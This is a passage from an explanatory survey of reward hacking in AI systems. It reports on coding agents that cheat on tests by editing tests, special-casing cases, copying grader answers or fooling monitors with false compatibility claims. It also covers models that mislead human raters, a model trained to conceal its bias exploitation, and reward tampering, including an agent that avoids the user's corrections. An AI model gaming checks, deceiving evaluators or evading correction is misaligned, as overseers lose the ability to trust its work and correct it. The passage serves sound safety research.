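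2. The policies with any given true return form a connected surface. Moving along this surface doesn't change the true return. Because the gradients are parallel, it doesn't change the simulated return either.

3. The simulated return therefore depends only on the true return. Since the gradients point the same way, it rises whenever the true return rises.

This argument holds whatever the reason the two returns differ. If the transition model is the same and the rewards differ, it proves the theorem of Skalse and colleagues as a special case. Like their theorem, the result doesn't show that the inversion is large or that training will reach it.

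### What carries over between rewards and models

The paper also proves that every case of model exploitation can be recast as reward hacking. Suppose policy A ranks above policy B in the real world, but below it in the simulator. A new reward function can then be defined as B's real-world occupancy measure minus A's. B ranks above A in the real world under this new reward, so the new reward and the original form a hackable pair.

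This result is weaker than it sounds, because the new reward matches the simulator's ranking of only one pair of policies. The construction uses the simulator only to select that pair, and reversing the sign of the original reward would also produce a hackable pair. So we can describe any single inversion as a fault in the reward, but it doesn't follow that a designer could replace a faulty simulator with an equivalent faulty reward.

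The converse is false. Suppose an agent must either always press a left button or always press a right button. One reward gives 1 for each left press and another gives 1 for each right press, so they rank the two policies oppositely. But no wrong belief about how the world responds could make always pressing right look better under the first reward, because the response doesn't affect which button the agent presses. The example needs this restriction to two policies, because a wrong belief could mislead an agent whose choice of button depended on its surroundings.

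Nearly every finite policy set allows an unhackable proxy reward that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. The paper shows by counterexample that this guarantee does not extend to transition models. Its task has two states and two actions, with a reward of 1 for choosing the action that matches the state. There are three policies: always match, never match, and always choose the first action. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first returns 10 and the second returns 0 under any transition model. The third returns between 0.5 and 9.5, because the agent is equally likely to start in either state. The three policies therefore rank in the same order under every transition model, so any unexploitable pair of models is also equivalent.

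No model in the counterexample is exploitable, although the paper describes the result as exploitation persisting in finite policy sets. The counterexample shows instead that a finite policy set does not guarantee a simplified model that is safe without being equivalent to the true one. A finite set does not make a given simulator safe either, since the walking robot had only two policies and its simulator still ranked them in the wrong order. The paper leaves open which tasks and finite policy sets allow a safe simplified model.

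### The safe horizon

Designers may not care about small inversions, so the paper calls two models *ε-exploitable* if one policy has a higher return than another in the first model but a lower return in the second, and both differences exceed a tolerance $\varepsilon$. It then examines how far ahead an agent can plan before an inversion of that size becomes possible.

The answer depends on the model error $\delta$. For each state and action, compare the probabilities that the two models give to every possible set of next states, and take the largest difference. The error $\delta$ is the largest such figure over all states and actions. The *effective horizon* is $1/(1-\gamma)$, roughly the number of steps that matter to the agent. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no two policies show an inversion larger than $\varepsilon$ as long as the effective horizon is at most

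$$H(\varepsilon,\delta)=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

For a tolerance of 1 and a model error of 0.01, the square root is √(0 + 400) = 20, so $H$ is (2 + 20)/2 = 11. The discount factor can therefore be at most 1 − 1/11, or about 0.91.

The proof starts from a known limit $B$ on how much any one policy's return can differ between the two models. With $h$ for the effective horizon,

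$$B=h-\frac{h}{1+(h-1)\delta}$$

Suppose the two models rank a pair of policies in opposite orders, each by a margin of more than $\varepsilon$. Then the changes in the two policies' returns between the models must add up to more than $2\varepsilon$. They can add up to at most $2B$, so this is impossible when $B\le\varepsilon$. Solving $B=\varepsilon$ for $h$ gives the formula.

The walking robot example shows that the limit can't be improved. At a horizon of 11, the gait that never causes a fall returns 11 and the other returns 11/1.1 = 10. The world and the simulator then differ by exactly 1 in each direction, and the difference grows with the horizon. With a discount factor of 0.99, the horizon is 100 and the gap is 49.7, almost half of the highest possible return. Keeping the gap below 1 at that horizon would require a model error of about 0.0001.

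This strictness comes partly from keeping the tolerance fixed while returns grow with the horizon. If the tolerance stays at 1, cutting the model error from 0.01 to 0.001 extends the safe horizon only from 11 steps to about 33. If the designer instead tolerates inversions of up to 10 percent of the highest possible return, the same cut extends it from about 12 steps to 112.

The formula gives little protection against bugs like the one in Feldt's simulator. It suits a simulator that is slightly wrong everywhere, because $\delta$ measures the error in the worst situation. A bug can leave a simulator correct almost everywhere and completely wrong in one place. If the simulator predicts a gentle stop where a real aircraft would break apart, $\delta$ is 1, and the safe horizon for a tolerance of 1 is only 2 steps. A low average error on ordinary behaviour doesn't help, for the same reason that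 it doesn't make a reward model safe to optimise.

### Coding agents that cheat on tests

A coding agent typically works in a *sandbox*, a closed-off computer where it can edit files and run programs. Unlike a walking robot, it may never move from a simulator to a more accurate environment. The mismatch is instead between how the sandbox works and how its designers thought it worked. The formal definition still applies, with the designers' understanding of the sandbox as the second transition model.

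In June 2025 METR reported that leading models, including OpenAI's o3, were cheating on its tests, in some cases by interfering with how the scoring program measured time. Rogero reproduces METR's results for several versions of a prompt. The original prompt led to cheating in 80 percent of runs. Adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80 percent, and when the prompt asked for only the methods that the designer probably intended, the rate was 95 percent. Two versions had the lowest rate, 70 percent. One asked the model not to reward hack, and the other explained that the work would support research on Alzheimer's disease. All the figures are multiples of 5 percent, which suggests about 20 runs per prompt, so the differences between them may be due to chance, but none of the requests came close to stopping the cheating.

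A small replication published by BlueDot, which runs AI safety projects, tested o3 on speeding up a training program. The model cheated in all ten runs, and clearer instructions didn't help. When warned that cheating would lead to disqualification, it cheated in three runs out of ten. The author considers the warning an effective but brittle remedy.

METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) concludes that the models know their cheating goes against what users want and cheat anyway. Later evidence is less clear. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found an explicit rationale in 72 percent of the exploits by models whose reasoning was visible, but the typical examples present the shortcut as a sensible way to save time. A model that reasons this way deliberately chose the shortcut but may not have recognised it as cheating.

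#### Tests that no honest program can pass

It is often hard to tell whether a program that passes its tests is a genuine solution. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this problem by making the tests contradict the written instructions. They used 349 repair tasks from real software projects and 103 shorter programming problems. They made two versions of each task, one with a wrong expected answer and one with two tests that contradicted each other. They told the agents to follow the instructions when the tests conflicted with them, so an agent could pass only by disobeying the instructions.

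On the software projects, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the tasks with one wrong answer and 54 percent of those with contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9 percent of the shorter problems with one wrong answer. The agents used four methods: editing the tests, writing objects that counted as equal to whatever the test expected, writing code that returned different results when called again, and writing special code for the tested cases. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods on the contradictory tests.

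Changes to the set-up had large effects, though these varied between models. The table gives cheating rates on the tasks with contradictory tests.

| Change | Tasks | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the agent to stop and report flawed tests | Shorter problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Same | Shorter problems | o3 | Over 85% | 33% |
| Similar strict instructions | Software projects | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
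| Same | Software projects | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Let the agent end the task by asking for human help | Software projects | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Same | Software projects | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The option to ask for help reduced cheating much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero for all models, but the agents also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved honest performance and stopped the agents from editing the tests, but they could still use the other methods of cheating. Allowing several attempts with feedback raised the average cheating rate from 33 to 38 percent and honest performance on the original tasks from 80 to 83 percent.

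Zhong and colleagues also used other language models to look for cheating in the transcripts. These monitors caught 86 to 89 percent of the cheats on the shorter problems but only 42 to 65 percent on the software projects. Some agents had claimed that code contradicting the instructions was needed for compatibility with older software, and the monitors accepted this explanation.

*ImpossibleBench* measures how an agent behaves on tests it can't pass honestly, so the cheating is unambiguous. But its cheating rates don't measure how often the same agent would cheat on a task it could solve.

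#### Shortcuts on tasks that can be done honestly

Thaman's benchmark covers this second situation. Its tasks have four themes: processing data, searching logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing damaged files. Each has six steps, and an agent can complete all of them honestly. The sandbox follows common practice in keeping some grading files where the agent can read them. A program outside the sandbox recomputes the results to check them, and a separate rule-based check scans the record of the agent's actions for shortcuts. A run can therefore count as both correct and an exploit.

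The rules sort exploits into six categories:

- *leakage*, or taking answers from nearby files that aren't part of the task;
- *tampering* with the code or settings used for evaluation;
- *sequence manipulation*, such as inventing the output of a skipped step;
- *proxy gaming*, or satisfying a superficial check of the output;
- *special-casing* the visible tests;
- *denial of evaluation*, or disrupting the grader to avoid a bad score.

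Among 13 models released in 2025 or earlier, the exploit rate ranged from 0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which started from the same base model but was then trained mainly on examples instead of with reinforcement learning, had a rate of 0.6 percent. This suggests that reinforcement learning encourages exploits, though the two models' training differed in other ways.

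Thaman then hardened the sandbox by protecting the evaluation files, limiting which files the agent could read, checking each step and randomising intermediate outputs. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2 to 82.8 percent. The 13 individual rates average only 4.6 percent, so the hardening comparison presumably covers a different mix of runs. Protecting the evaluation files and limiting file access each had the largest effects on their own, reducing exploits by 41.5 and 36.9 percent.

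Thaman made harder versions of the tasks, with longer honest solutions but the same shortcuts. Successful honest runs took a median of 23 tool calls, up from 12. The exploit rate rose to 1.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.2 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 22.3 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The first two increases are too small to be convincing on their own, but the rate rose for all 13 models. Exploits also became much more common once a chain of tasks reached its fifth step, the first that the agent couldn't check for itself.

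By contrast, Zhong and colleagues' agents cheated more on the impossible versions of easy tasks than on those of hard ones. The results are compatible because difficulty affects different things in the two benchmarks. In Thaman's harder tasks, only the honest solution gets longer, so the shortcut becomes relatively more attractive. No honest solution can pass the tests in *ImpossibleBench*, and an agent may have to understand a complicated program even to cheat on them.

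### Is a weak test a bug or a wrong reward?

Lehman and colleagues class weak tests as misspecified objectives and put physics bugs in a separate category, "unintended debugging". Krakovna and colleagues instead treat the training environment as part of the task specification, along with the reward, so they count a bug in either as a misspecified task.

One way to distinguish a bug in the environment from a wrong reward is to imagine repairing the environment so that it responds as the designers assumed, without changing the reward function. If the behaviour would then score badly, the environment was at fault. Feldt's violent braking exploited a bug, because it would have scored terribly with correct arithmetic. Sims's towers would still have gained speed by falling, so the fault there was in the reward.

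Many weak unit tests are wrong rewards rather than bugs in the environment. Lehman and colleagues describe a case involving GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs. GenProg was given a program that was supposed to sort numbers, and the tests checked whether the output was in order. It made the program return an empty list, which counts as sorted. The computer ran the program correctly and the tests worked as written, so no repair to the environment would have changed the score. Preventing this required a test that also checked whether the output contained all the original numbers.

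Leaked answers are usually faults in the environment. In one of Thaman's tasks, o3 was supposed to search a large log for certain records. Instead, it found the grader's file of precomputed answers and copied them. When Thaman removed access to that file, o3 solved the task honestly. The test of correctness worked, since the answers were right both times. The fault was that the environment left the answers where the agent could read them.

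A case from *ImpossibleBench* is harder to classify. Zhong and colleagues had altered a test to require that a copied object refer to a different Python class from the original, when both should refer to the same class. Claude Sonnet 3.7 changed the test to require the same class and added a comment explaining why the altered version made no sense. The explanation was sound, and the new test was better than the one it replaced. The edit was still cheating, because the model had been instructed not to modify the tests and the honest response was to stop and report the problem.

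Correcting either of two faults would have prevented this cheat. The test required the wrong behaviour, which is a fault in the reward, and the agent could edit the test file, which the designers could have made read-only. Because the agent changed the test that produced its score, the case also fits the definition of reward tampering.

The imagined repair gives no clear answer when the same program acts as both environment and reward. In another case from Lehman and colleagues, researchers searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, scoring each one with a physicists' model of the forces between atoms. The search put every atom at the same point. This looks like a simulator bug, because the physicists did want low energy and the correct laws of physics would have given this arrangement a bad score. But the faulty model was also the reward function, and Lehman and colleagues class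 the case as a misspecified objective. Test programs for code often have both roles too, since they run the submitted program and determine whether it passes. Whether a flaw in such a test program counts as a bug or a wrong reward depends on where we draw the line between environment and reward.

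## Fooling the evaluator

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind tried to train a simulated robot to grasp objects, using the judgements of people who watched video clips of it. The robot instead learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on video. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), by Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Alex Ray, describes the case.

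In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of clips of an agent's behaviour, asked them to choose the better one, and trained the agent on a reward model fitted to their choices. People gave feedback on less than 1 percent of the agent's behaviour, so if they misjudge a few clips, the mistake also affects the reward for behaviour that nobody watched.

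A behaviour *fools the evaluator* if it scores well because the evaluator missed or misunderstood what happened, and the evaluator would otherwise have scored it correctly. We can test for this by correcting the evaluator's understanding of what happened, keeping its standards the same, and asking for the score again. Adding the white lines was roughly this test, since it changed what the viewers could see but not what they counted as a grasp. A better view of the boat in the lagoon would not have changed its score, so the boat did not fool the evaluator. The hand also didn't alter the camera or the recording, which would have been tampering with the reward channel.

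### An evaluator who sees only part of the run

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse what happens when people judge an agent from incomplete observations. Let $G(s)$ be the true return of a run $s$. The evaluator sees only an observation $O(s)$, which several runs may share, and has a belief $B$ about which of them produced it. The run's *apparent return* is the average return under that belief:

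$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\sum_{s'}B(s'\mid O(s))\,G(s')$$

The evaluator compares runs by apparent return, and picks the higher one more reliably when the difference is larger. Standard training assumes the evaluator saw everything. With enough data, it learns the apparent return, $G_{\text{obs}}$, up to a constant, and selects the policy with the highest average apparent return, $J_{\text{obs}}$, rather than the one with the highest true return, $J$.

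A run's *overestimation error* $E^+$ is the amount by which its apparent return exceeds its true return, or zero if it doesn't. The *underestimation error* $E^-$ is the same in the other direction. A bar denotes the average over a policy's runs. Relative to a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a policy $\pi$ exhibits

- *deceptive inflation* if $\bar E^+(\pi)>\bar E^+(\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)>J_{\text{obs}}(\pi_{\text{ref}})$;
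- *overjustification* if $\bar E^-(\pi)<\bar E^-(\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and $J(\pi)<J(\pi_{\text{ref}})$.

In the first case, the agent looks better partly because the evaluator overrates it more. In the second, the agent earns less true return and the evaluator underrates it less.

Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these must occur whenever training goes wrong in this way. A policy that maximizes apparent return $J_{\text{obs}}$ but not true return $J$ has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than a policy that does the reverse. Its gap $J_{\text{obs}}-J$, which equals $\bar E^+-\bar E^-$, is therefore larger. This means that it has a higher $\bar E^+$, which is deceptive inflation, or a lower $\bar E^-$, which is overjustification, or both.

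Their main example is an agent that installs software while a user reads the log. Installing a driver is worth 1. The agent can then stop, or try to install a second program, which is worth 10 if it succeeds and −5 if it fails. It can also suppress error messages, but a suppressed failure is worth −6 because the user dislikes concealment. A suppressed failure leaves the same log as stopping after the driver. The user's suspicion is the probability they give to a hidden failure when they see this log.

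| Policy after the driver | True return (50% success) | Apparent return (50% suspicion) | True return (10% success) | Apparent return (90% suspicion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Install and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install and suppress errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

If the agent succeeds half the time and the evaluator sees a 50 percent chance that a short log hides a failure, the short log has an apparent return of −2, halfway between 1 for stopping and −5 for a hidden failure. An openly logged failure has a return of −4, so a hidden failure looks better to the evaluator. Training therefore produces a policy that suppresses errors, although logging them has a higher true return. Suppression is deceptive inflation here because it raises the overestimation error from 0 to 1.5.

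Suspicion above 5/6 would remove the incentive to hide failures, but it creates another problem, overjustification. In the last two columns, the installation will probably fail, so the agent should stop. But the suspicious user reads the short log as a likely cover-up, so training leads the agent to attempt the installation openly. The agent loses 3.5 in true return, and the underestimation error falls from 5.4 to 0.

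### When feedback still reveals the true return

The two returns are equal on average if the evaluator is an ideal reasoner who knows exactly which policy the agent follows. For example, a user who knew that the agent always tried to install the program and suppressed errors would read every short log as a failure. Lang and colleagues consider this assumption unrealistic, and instead ask what a learning system could infer if it knew the evaluator's beliefs.

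Let $\Gamma$ be the map from rewards to returns, and treat $B$ as the map from returns to the evaluator's estimates. Their Theorem 5.2 states that unlimited feedback determines the true return, up to a constant, if and only if

$$\ker B\cap\operatorname{im}\Gamma=\{0\}$$

Any change to the rewards that alters the return of some run must also alter the evaluator's estimate for some observation. Otherwise, two different sets of values produce the same feedback, and no amount of feedback can show which set is correct.

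The installation example fails this condition because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. If the user considers the two cases equally likely, they would give the same feedback with a reward of 10 for each case as with 0 for success without suppression and 20 for success with it, since both sets average 10. A system that inferred the second set would still suppress errors, even with a correct model of the user's beliefs.

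In a second example, the agent installs the programming language Python and then, optionally, the NumPy library. If NumPy installs successfully but silently, the log looks the same as if the agent had stopped after Python. The condition still holds, because feedback on runs that the user can identify determines the value of stopping, and the value of the silent installation can then be worked out from the estimate for the shared log.

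A learner that knew the evaluator's beliefs chose the best policy in three of four small simulations where standard training chose the wrong one. Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck, because the feedback left the true return ambiguous. They also prove that, when the condition holds, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return. But a developer would have to estimate these beliefs for real people, who differ from each other and don't form beliefs about every detail of a complex environment.

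### Missing information, poor judgement and different tastes

The people who watched the hovering hand lacked information. Other evaluators have the information they need and still judge wrongly, for example when a rater has the source text but no time to read it. In both cases, at least if the evaluator is a person, they hold a false belief, either that the hand is holding the object or that the answer is right.

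*Sycophancy*, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or candour, doesn't always involve a false belief. Suppose a writer knows that a poem is mediocre but enjoys praise, and gives a high rating to an answer that calls it superb. Telling the writer more about the poem wouldn't change the rating. The evaluator has a taste that the designer doesn't share, so a reward built from such ratings is a misspecified objective. But suppose a user is wrong about a tax rule and approves of an answer that repeats the mistake. Correcting the user's belief would lower the rating, so this case counts as fooling the evaluator, even though the user held the false belief before seeing the answer. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* doesn't separate the two cases. It groups all sycophancy with verbosity, as ways of amplifying surface traits that raters tend to reward.

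The distinction is harder to apply to automatic evaluators. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes *tool-call hacking* by search agents whose reward depends on the format of their tool calls and the correctness of their final answers. The agents run searches, but their reasoning doesn't depend on the results, and their answers stay the same even when the retrieved text is changed in a way that matters. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of observing whether an agent used its evidence. But a reward based only on format and correctness wouldn't include that information even if it were available, so the objective is misspecified. A judge told to reward answers grounded in evidence, but shown only the final answer, would be a fooled evaluator.

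### Evidence from human evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training from human feedback makes wrong answers more convincing. They trained two language models with about 7 billion parameters, one to answer questions about long stories and the other to write programs. People judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. The judges had three minutes for each answer and could consult the story, or ten minutes for each program and could test it.

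| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved. The last two columns cover only questions that the models got wrong both before and after training, so they compare how convincing the errors were. After training, the first model defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more plausible invented evidence. The second model wrote programs that were harder to read and passed the simple tests that evaluators tended to write. Evaluators spent slightly longer on each program after training, so carelessness doesn't explain the programming result.

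Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, cast doubt on whether the training was ordinary. They examined the code and found that the reward models for the story questions were never given the stories, so these models could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The language model was given only the beginning of each story, which in about 86 to 88 percent of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. When they reran the training with the general reward model, the language model answered with the same letter about 98 percent of the time.

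They then gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer language model with a long enough context window, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. When they withheld the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance. They no longer saw hacking, which they define as rising reward with falling accuracy. This test is narrower than the original one by Wen and colleagues, who looked for approval that rises without a matching rise in correctness. A model that stays near chance while its reward climbs could still fit that description.

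Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, retrain with the task-specific reward model or rerun the programming experiment, whose original code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. The human results therefore still show that those particular models misled people, but they are weak evidence that well-designed training would produce models that do the same. The experiment with story questions mixed two ways of fooling an evaluator. The reward model lacked the information it needed, while the people had that information but were given only three minutes to use it.

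The criticism concerns training on the judgements of annotators, who rate answers as a task. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that production systems trained on user feedback have misled people. Users may be easier than annotators to please with a wrong answer, because they rate replies to their own questions and hope for particular results.

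### Evidence from reward models

Reward models are easier to test than people, because researchers can run them on thousands of answers. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, built a set of 1,203 pairs, each with a good answer and a flawed one. For the legal and policy questions, a language model rewrote each good answer to introduce one flaw while keeping its length and structure, and law students checked the results. The pairs fall into five categories:

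- *surface-form mimicry*, such as citing fake or unsupported authority;
- *broken reasoning*, such as leaving out a required step;
- *sycophantic hacking*, which includes agreeing too readily with the user and removing appropriate caveats;
- *off-topic answers*, which respond to a related but different question;
- *style over substance*, where polished writing hides an error.

These categories don't match the causes of failure one for one. A reward model that can't look up citations lacks the information to detect a fake one, but it has all the information it needs to reject an answer that leaves out a step. Removing a caveat can exploit either the model's bias toward confident answers or its failure to detect that the caveat mattered.

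Eight open reward models scored the good answer higher in an average of 67.5 to 84.1 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for random choice. Results for some flaws were much worse. One model with 3 billion parameters scored the good answer higher in only 21 percent of the pairs where the flawed answer had its caveats removed. Training a language model on those scores would strongly reward it for sounding certain. The largest model tested, with 20 billion parameters, had a lower average than two smaller ones.

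HARVE itself is a method for repairing a reward model without retraining it. The models tested compute a score as $w\cdot h$, where $h$ is a list of numbers that represents the answer and $w$ is a fixed list of weights. For each chosen flaw, the method takes the pairs where the reward model preferred the flawed answer and finds the average difference in $h$ between the flawed and good answers. With $P$ for the projection onto the directions found in this way, the new weights are

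$$w_{\text{new}}=w-\alpha Pw$$

At $\alpha=1$, the average advantage of the flawed answers in those pairs falls to exactly zero, and above 1 it becomes a disadvantage. The researchers chose values between 1.1 and 2.5, so the repaired models penalise the features associated with each flaw rather than just ignoring them.

For the chosen flaws, the share of new pairs in which the reward model preferred the good answer rose by an average of 21.1 percentage points. The paper reports improvement on the remaining flaws for all eight models, but its results show declines of up to 1.9 points for three of them. More importantly, the researchers didn't train any language model on the repaired rewards, and a reward model repaired for some flaws can still reward others that optimisation finds.

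Pairs like these are one half of a *stress test* for an evaluator. They keep the form of an answer fixed and change its content, which should change the score. The other half rewrites an answer without changing its meaning, which should not change the score. Such tests can reveal a weakness before a model learns to exploit it in training, but someone has to check that the rewritten answers have the same meaning as the originals.

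Detecting reward hacking during training also needs an independent standard. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) tested six automatic detectors on 2,156 expert-labelled episodes, mostly from games and simulated robots. About 78 percent of the episodes flagged were real cases of reward hacking, and the detectors found about 82 percent of all cases. Two of the six compare the proxy with the true objective, which isn't possible when the fooled evaluator is the best judge available.

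### Whether fooling someone requires intent

The hovering hand shows that a system can fool its evaluator without intending to. The robot began by acting at random, and training made the behaviours that won comparisons more common. The robot only had to learn that certain hand positions earned more reward. Training didn't give it a model of the viewer or require it to form one.

The behaviour can still arguably be called deception. Lang and colleagues base their term "deceptive inflation" on a definition by Park and colleagues, who count as deception the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. The viewers of the hand formed a false belief, and the robot learned to hover because that belief produced reward, so the case differs from an unlucky camera angle. Biologists similarly call it deception when a harmless fly has the stripes of a wasp. Park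 and colleagues' definition is also practical, because an observer can apply it without knowing what goes on inside the system.

The main argument against calling this deception is that "pursuit" suggests a goal, and in ordinary use a deceiver intends to mislead. Ward and colleagues include intention in their formal definition for this reason. Whether a system intends to mislead affects what we should expect it to do next. If someone moved the camera without retraining the robot, a robot that intended to fool the viewer would move its hand into the new line of sight. A robot that had only learned which positions earned reward would keep its hand in the old place, and the viewer would see that it wasn't touching the object. OpenAI doesn't report such a test, but its description of the training gives no reason to expect that the robot would move its hand into the new line of sight.

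Lang and colleagues' definition doesn't require the false impression to cause the higher score. Suppose a new policy does much better on one task, and the evaluator slightly overrates it on another. Both the apparent return and the overestimation error have risen, so the policy exhibits deceptive inflation, although nearly all of its improvement is real.

Whether "fooling" implies intent matters for detection. Wen and colleagues call the behaviour they studied "unintended sophistry", where "unintended" refers to the developers' intentions, not the model's. They tested a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on their own model and on one that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code in response to a trigger. The probe detected the triggered flaws almost perfectly but did little better than chance on their own model's errors. One possible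 explanation is that their model didn't represent its programs as wrong. If so, a method that looks for concealed knowledge would miss such a model, even though its errors fool people.

"Fooling the evaluator" is therefore the better name for the whole class, because it describes the evaluator's mistake without assuming anything about the system's aims. Calling a system deceptive requires further evidence, such as behaviour that adapts to what the evaluator can see. Some language models have been deliberately built to meet this stricter standard. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a model trained both to exploit the biases of reward models and to conceal that it does so. Its answers might look the same to a rater as those of a model that had simply drifted towards whatever scored well, but the two models could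 answer very differently when questioned about their behaviour.

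## Tampering with the reward channel

An agent that fools its evaluator gives an intact scoring process something misleading to score. An agent might also interfere with the process itself. Leike and colleagues divide reward hacking along this line. In *reward gaming*, the agent exploits a reward function that wrongly gives high reward to some undesired behaviour. In *reward tampering*, it interferes with the process that computes the reward. They list four parts of that process that an agent could interfere with:

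- the *feedback* that trains the reward model, for example by pressuring the people who give it;
- the *observation* that the reward model scores, for example by taping a picture over the camera lens;
- the *code* that implements the reward model, for example by rewriting it to return the maximum;
- the *stored signal*, for example by overwriting the number in the computer's memory.

Tampering is also called *wireheading*. The name comes from experiments in the 1950s in which rats with electrodes in their brains' pleasure centres pressed a button to stimulate themselves and neglected to eat and sleep.

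### Intended and implemented rewards

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, make the distinction formal by treating the reward function as something that can change during a run. They write the reward in state $S$ as $R(S;\Theta)$, where $\Theta$ stands for the settings of the scoring program. The *intended* settings $\Theta_*$ give the true reward. The *implemented* settings $\Theta_t$ are the ones in force at step $t$, and they determine the reward the agent observes:

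$$\text{observed: } R(S_t;\Theta_t)\qquad\qquad \text{intended: } R(S_t;\Theta_*)$$

The implemented settings can change because the user corrects them or because the agent's actions affect them. An agent can affect them without tampering, since showing its work to the user may prompt a useful correction. The paper therefore adds *intended conditions*, the circumstances under which the user expects the implemented reward to match the intended one, at least eventually. These conditions typically require the agent to leave the source code and the feedback alone. An agent tampers with its reward function if it influences the function by breaking one of these conditions.

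This gives three types of tampering:

- *Reward-function tampering* changes the implemented reward function in a way that breaks an intended condition.
- *Feedback tampering* is a form of reward-function tampering that works through training or updates. In a hypothetical example, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer writes its own update, which always gives the maximum reward.
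- *Input tampering* leaves the function alone and corrupts the information it receives. A hypothetical self-driving car might find a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and then stop driving.

To find out when an agent has a reason to tamper, Everitt and colleagues draw *causal influence diagrams*. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else. Solid arrows show what can causally affect what, and dotted arrows show what the agent knows when it decides. The agent has an *instrumental goal* to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event raises its observed reward. A variable can therefore be worth influencing only if it lies on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward. With a changeable reward function, an action $A_1$ has two short paths to the next reward:

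$$A_1\to S_2\to R_2\qquad\qquad A_1\to\Theta_2\to R_2$$

The designers want the agent to use the left path, which runs through the state of the world. The right path runs through the settings. An arrow shows only that one thing can depend on another, so a diagram can prove that an agent has no reason to tamper but not that it has one.

### Rocks and diamonds

The paper's running example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds towards a goal area. The user wants diamonds there and no rocks. Two numbers on the floor of the grid, one for diamonds and one for rocks, set the observed reward at each step:

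$$R_t=\Theta^{\text{diamond}}_t\times(\text{diamonds in goal area})+\Theta^{\text{rock}}_t\times(\text{rocks in goal area})$$

Both settings start out wrong, with rocks worth +1 and diamonds −1. If the agent visits the user's tile, the user corrects both. If the agent steps on a setting's tile, that setting flips between −1 and +1. The agent is meant to avoid walking around the user or stepping on the settings.

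Suppose the grid has one diamond and two rocks, and all three fit in the goal area. Three agents then end up as follows:

| Agent | Final settings (diamond, rock) | In the goal area | Observed reward per step | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | +1, +1 | Diamond and both rocks | 3 | −1 |
| TI-considering | −1, +1 | Both rocks | 2 | −2 |
| TI-ignoring | +1, −1 | Diamond | 1 | 1 |

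The *standard* agent maximises whatever reward it will observe. It makes both settings positive and collects everything.

The other two agents use *current-reward optimisation*, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2007 for programs that can rewrite their own code. At step $k$, such an agent scores every imagined future with the current settings, $\Theta_k$. It maximises the sum of $R(S_t;\Theta_k)$ over future steps, whereas the standard agent maximises the sum of $R(S_t;\Theta_t)$. Flipping a setting no longer raises the score of a future with rocks in it, but it can still change what the agent does later, because the agent will then score its plans with the new settings. Everitt and colleagues call this problem time-inconsistency (TI).

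A *TI-considering* agent takes the problem into account. It currently values rocks and foresees that, if corrected, it would push the rocks out to make room for the diamond. That would be a loss by its current settings, so it avoids the user, leaves the settings alone and gathers rocks. It never rewrites its reward function, but avoiding the user is still tampering because it breaks an intended condition.

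A *TI-ignoring* agent plans as if its current settings will guide all its future choices. It sees no disadvantage in meeting the user, so it doesn't go out of its way to avoid them. The user corrects the settings, and from then on the agent pursues the diamond.

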